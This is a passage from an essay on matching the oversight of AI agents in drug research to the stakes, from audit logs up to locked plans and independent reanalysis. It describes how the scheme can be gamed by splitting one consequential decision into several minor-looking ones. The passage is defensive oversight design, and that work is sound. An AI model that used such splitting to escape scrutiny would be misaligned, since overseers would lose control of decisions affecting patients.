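Checks should therefore match the stakes. Epstein and Niazi make a similar argument about trials, saying that each evidence requirement should be tied to a specific uncertainty it is meant to resolve. A near-copy of an existing biological drug may not need a new efficacy trial if laboratory comparisons have already answered the question, but a drug with an untested target does need one. Automatic logs and occasional audits may be enough for an agent that ranks compounds a laboratory will test next week. An agent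 whose analysis alone decides which patients receive a drug needs a locked plan, an independent reanalysis and a test against patients' results.

This approach can also be gamed, because an operator who wants light checks can divide one important decision into ten that each look minor. An agent might choose which patients to exclude, then how to handle missing data, then which outcome to put first, and together those choices could determine whether a trial succeeds. Whoever sets the level of checking should look at the final decision and everything that leads to it, and someone other than the operator should classify the risk.
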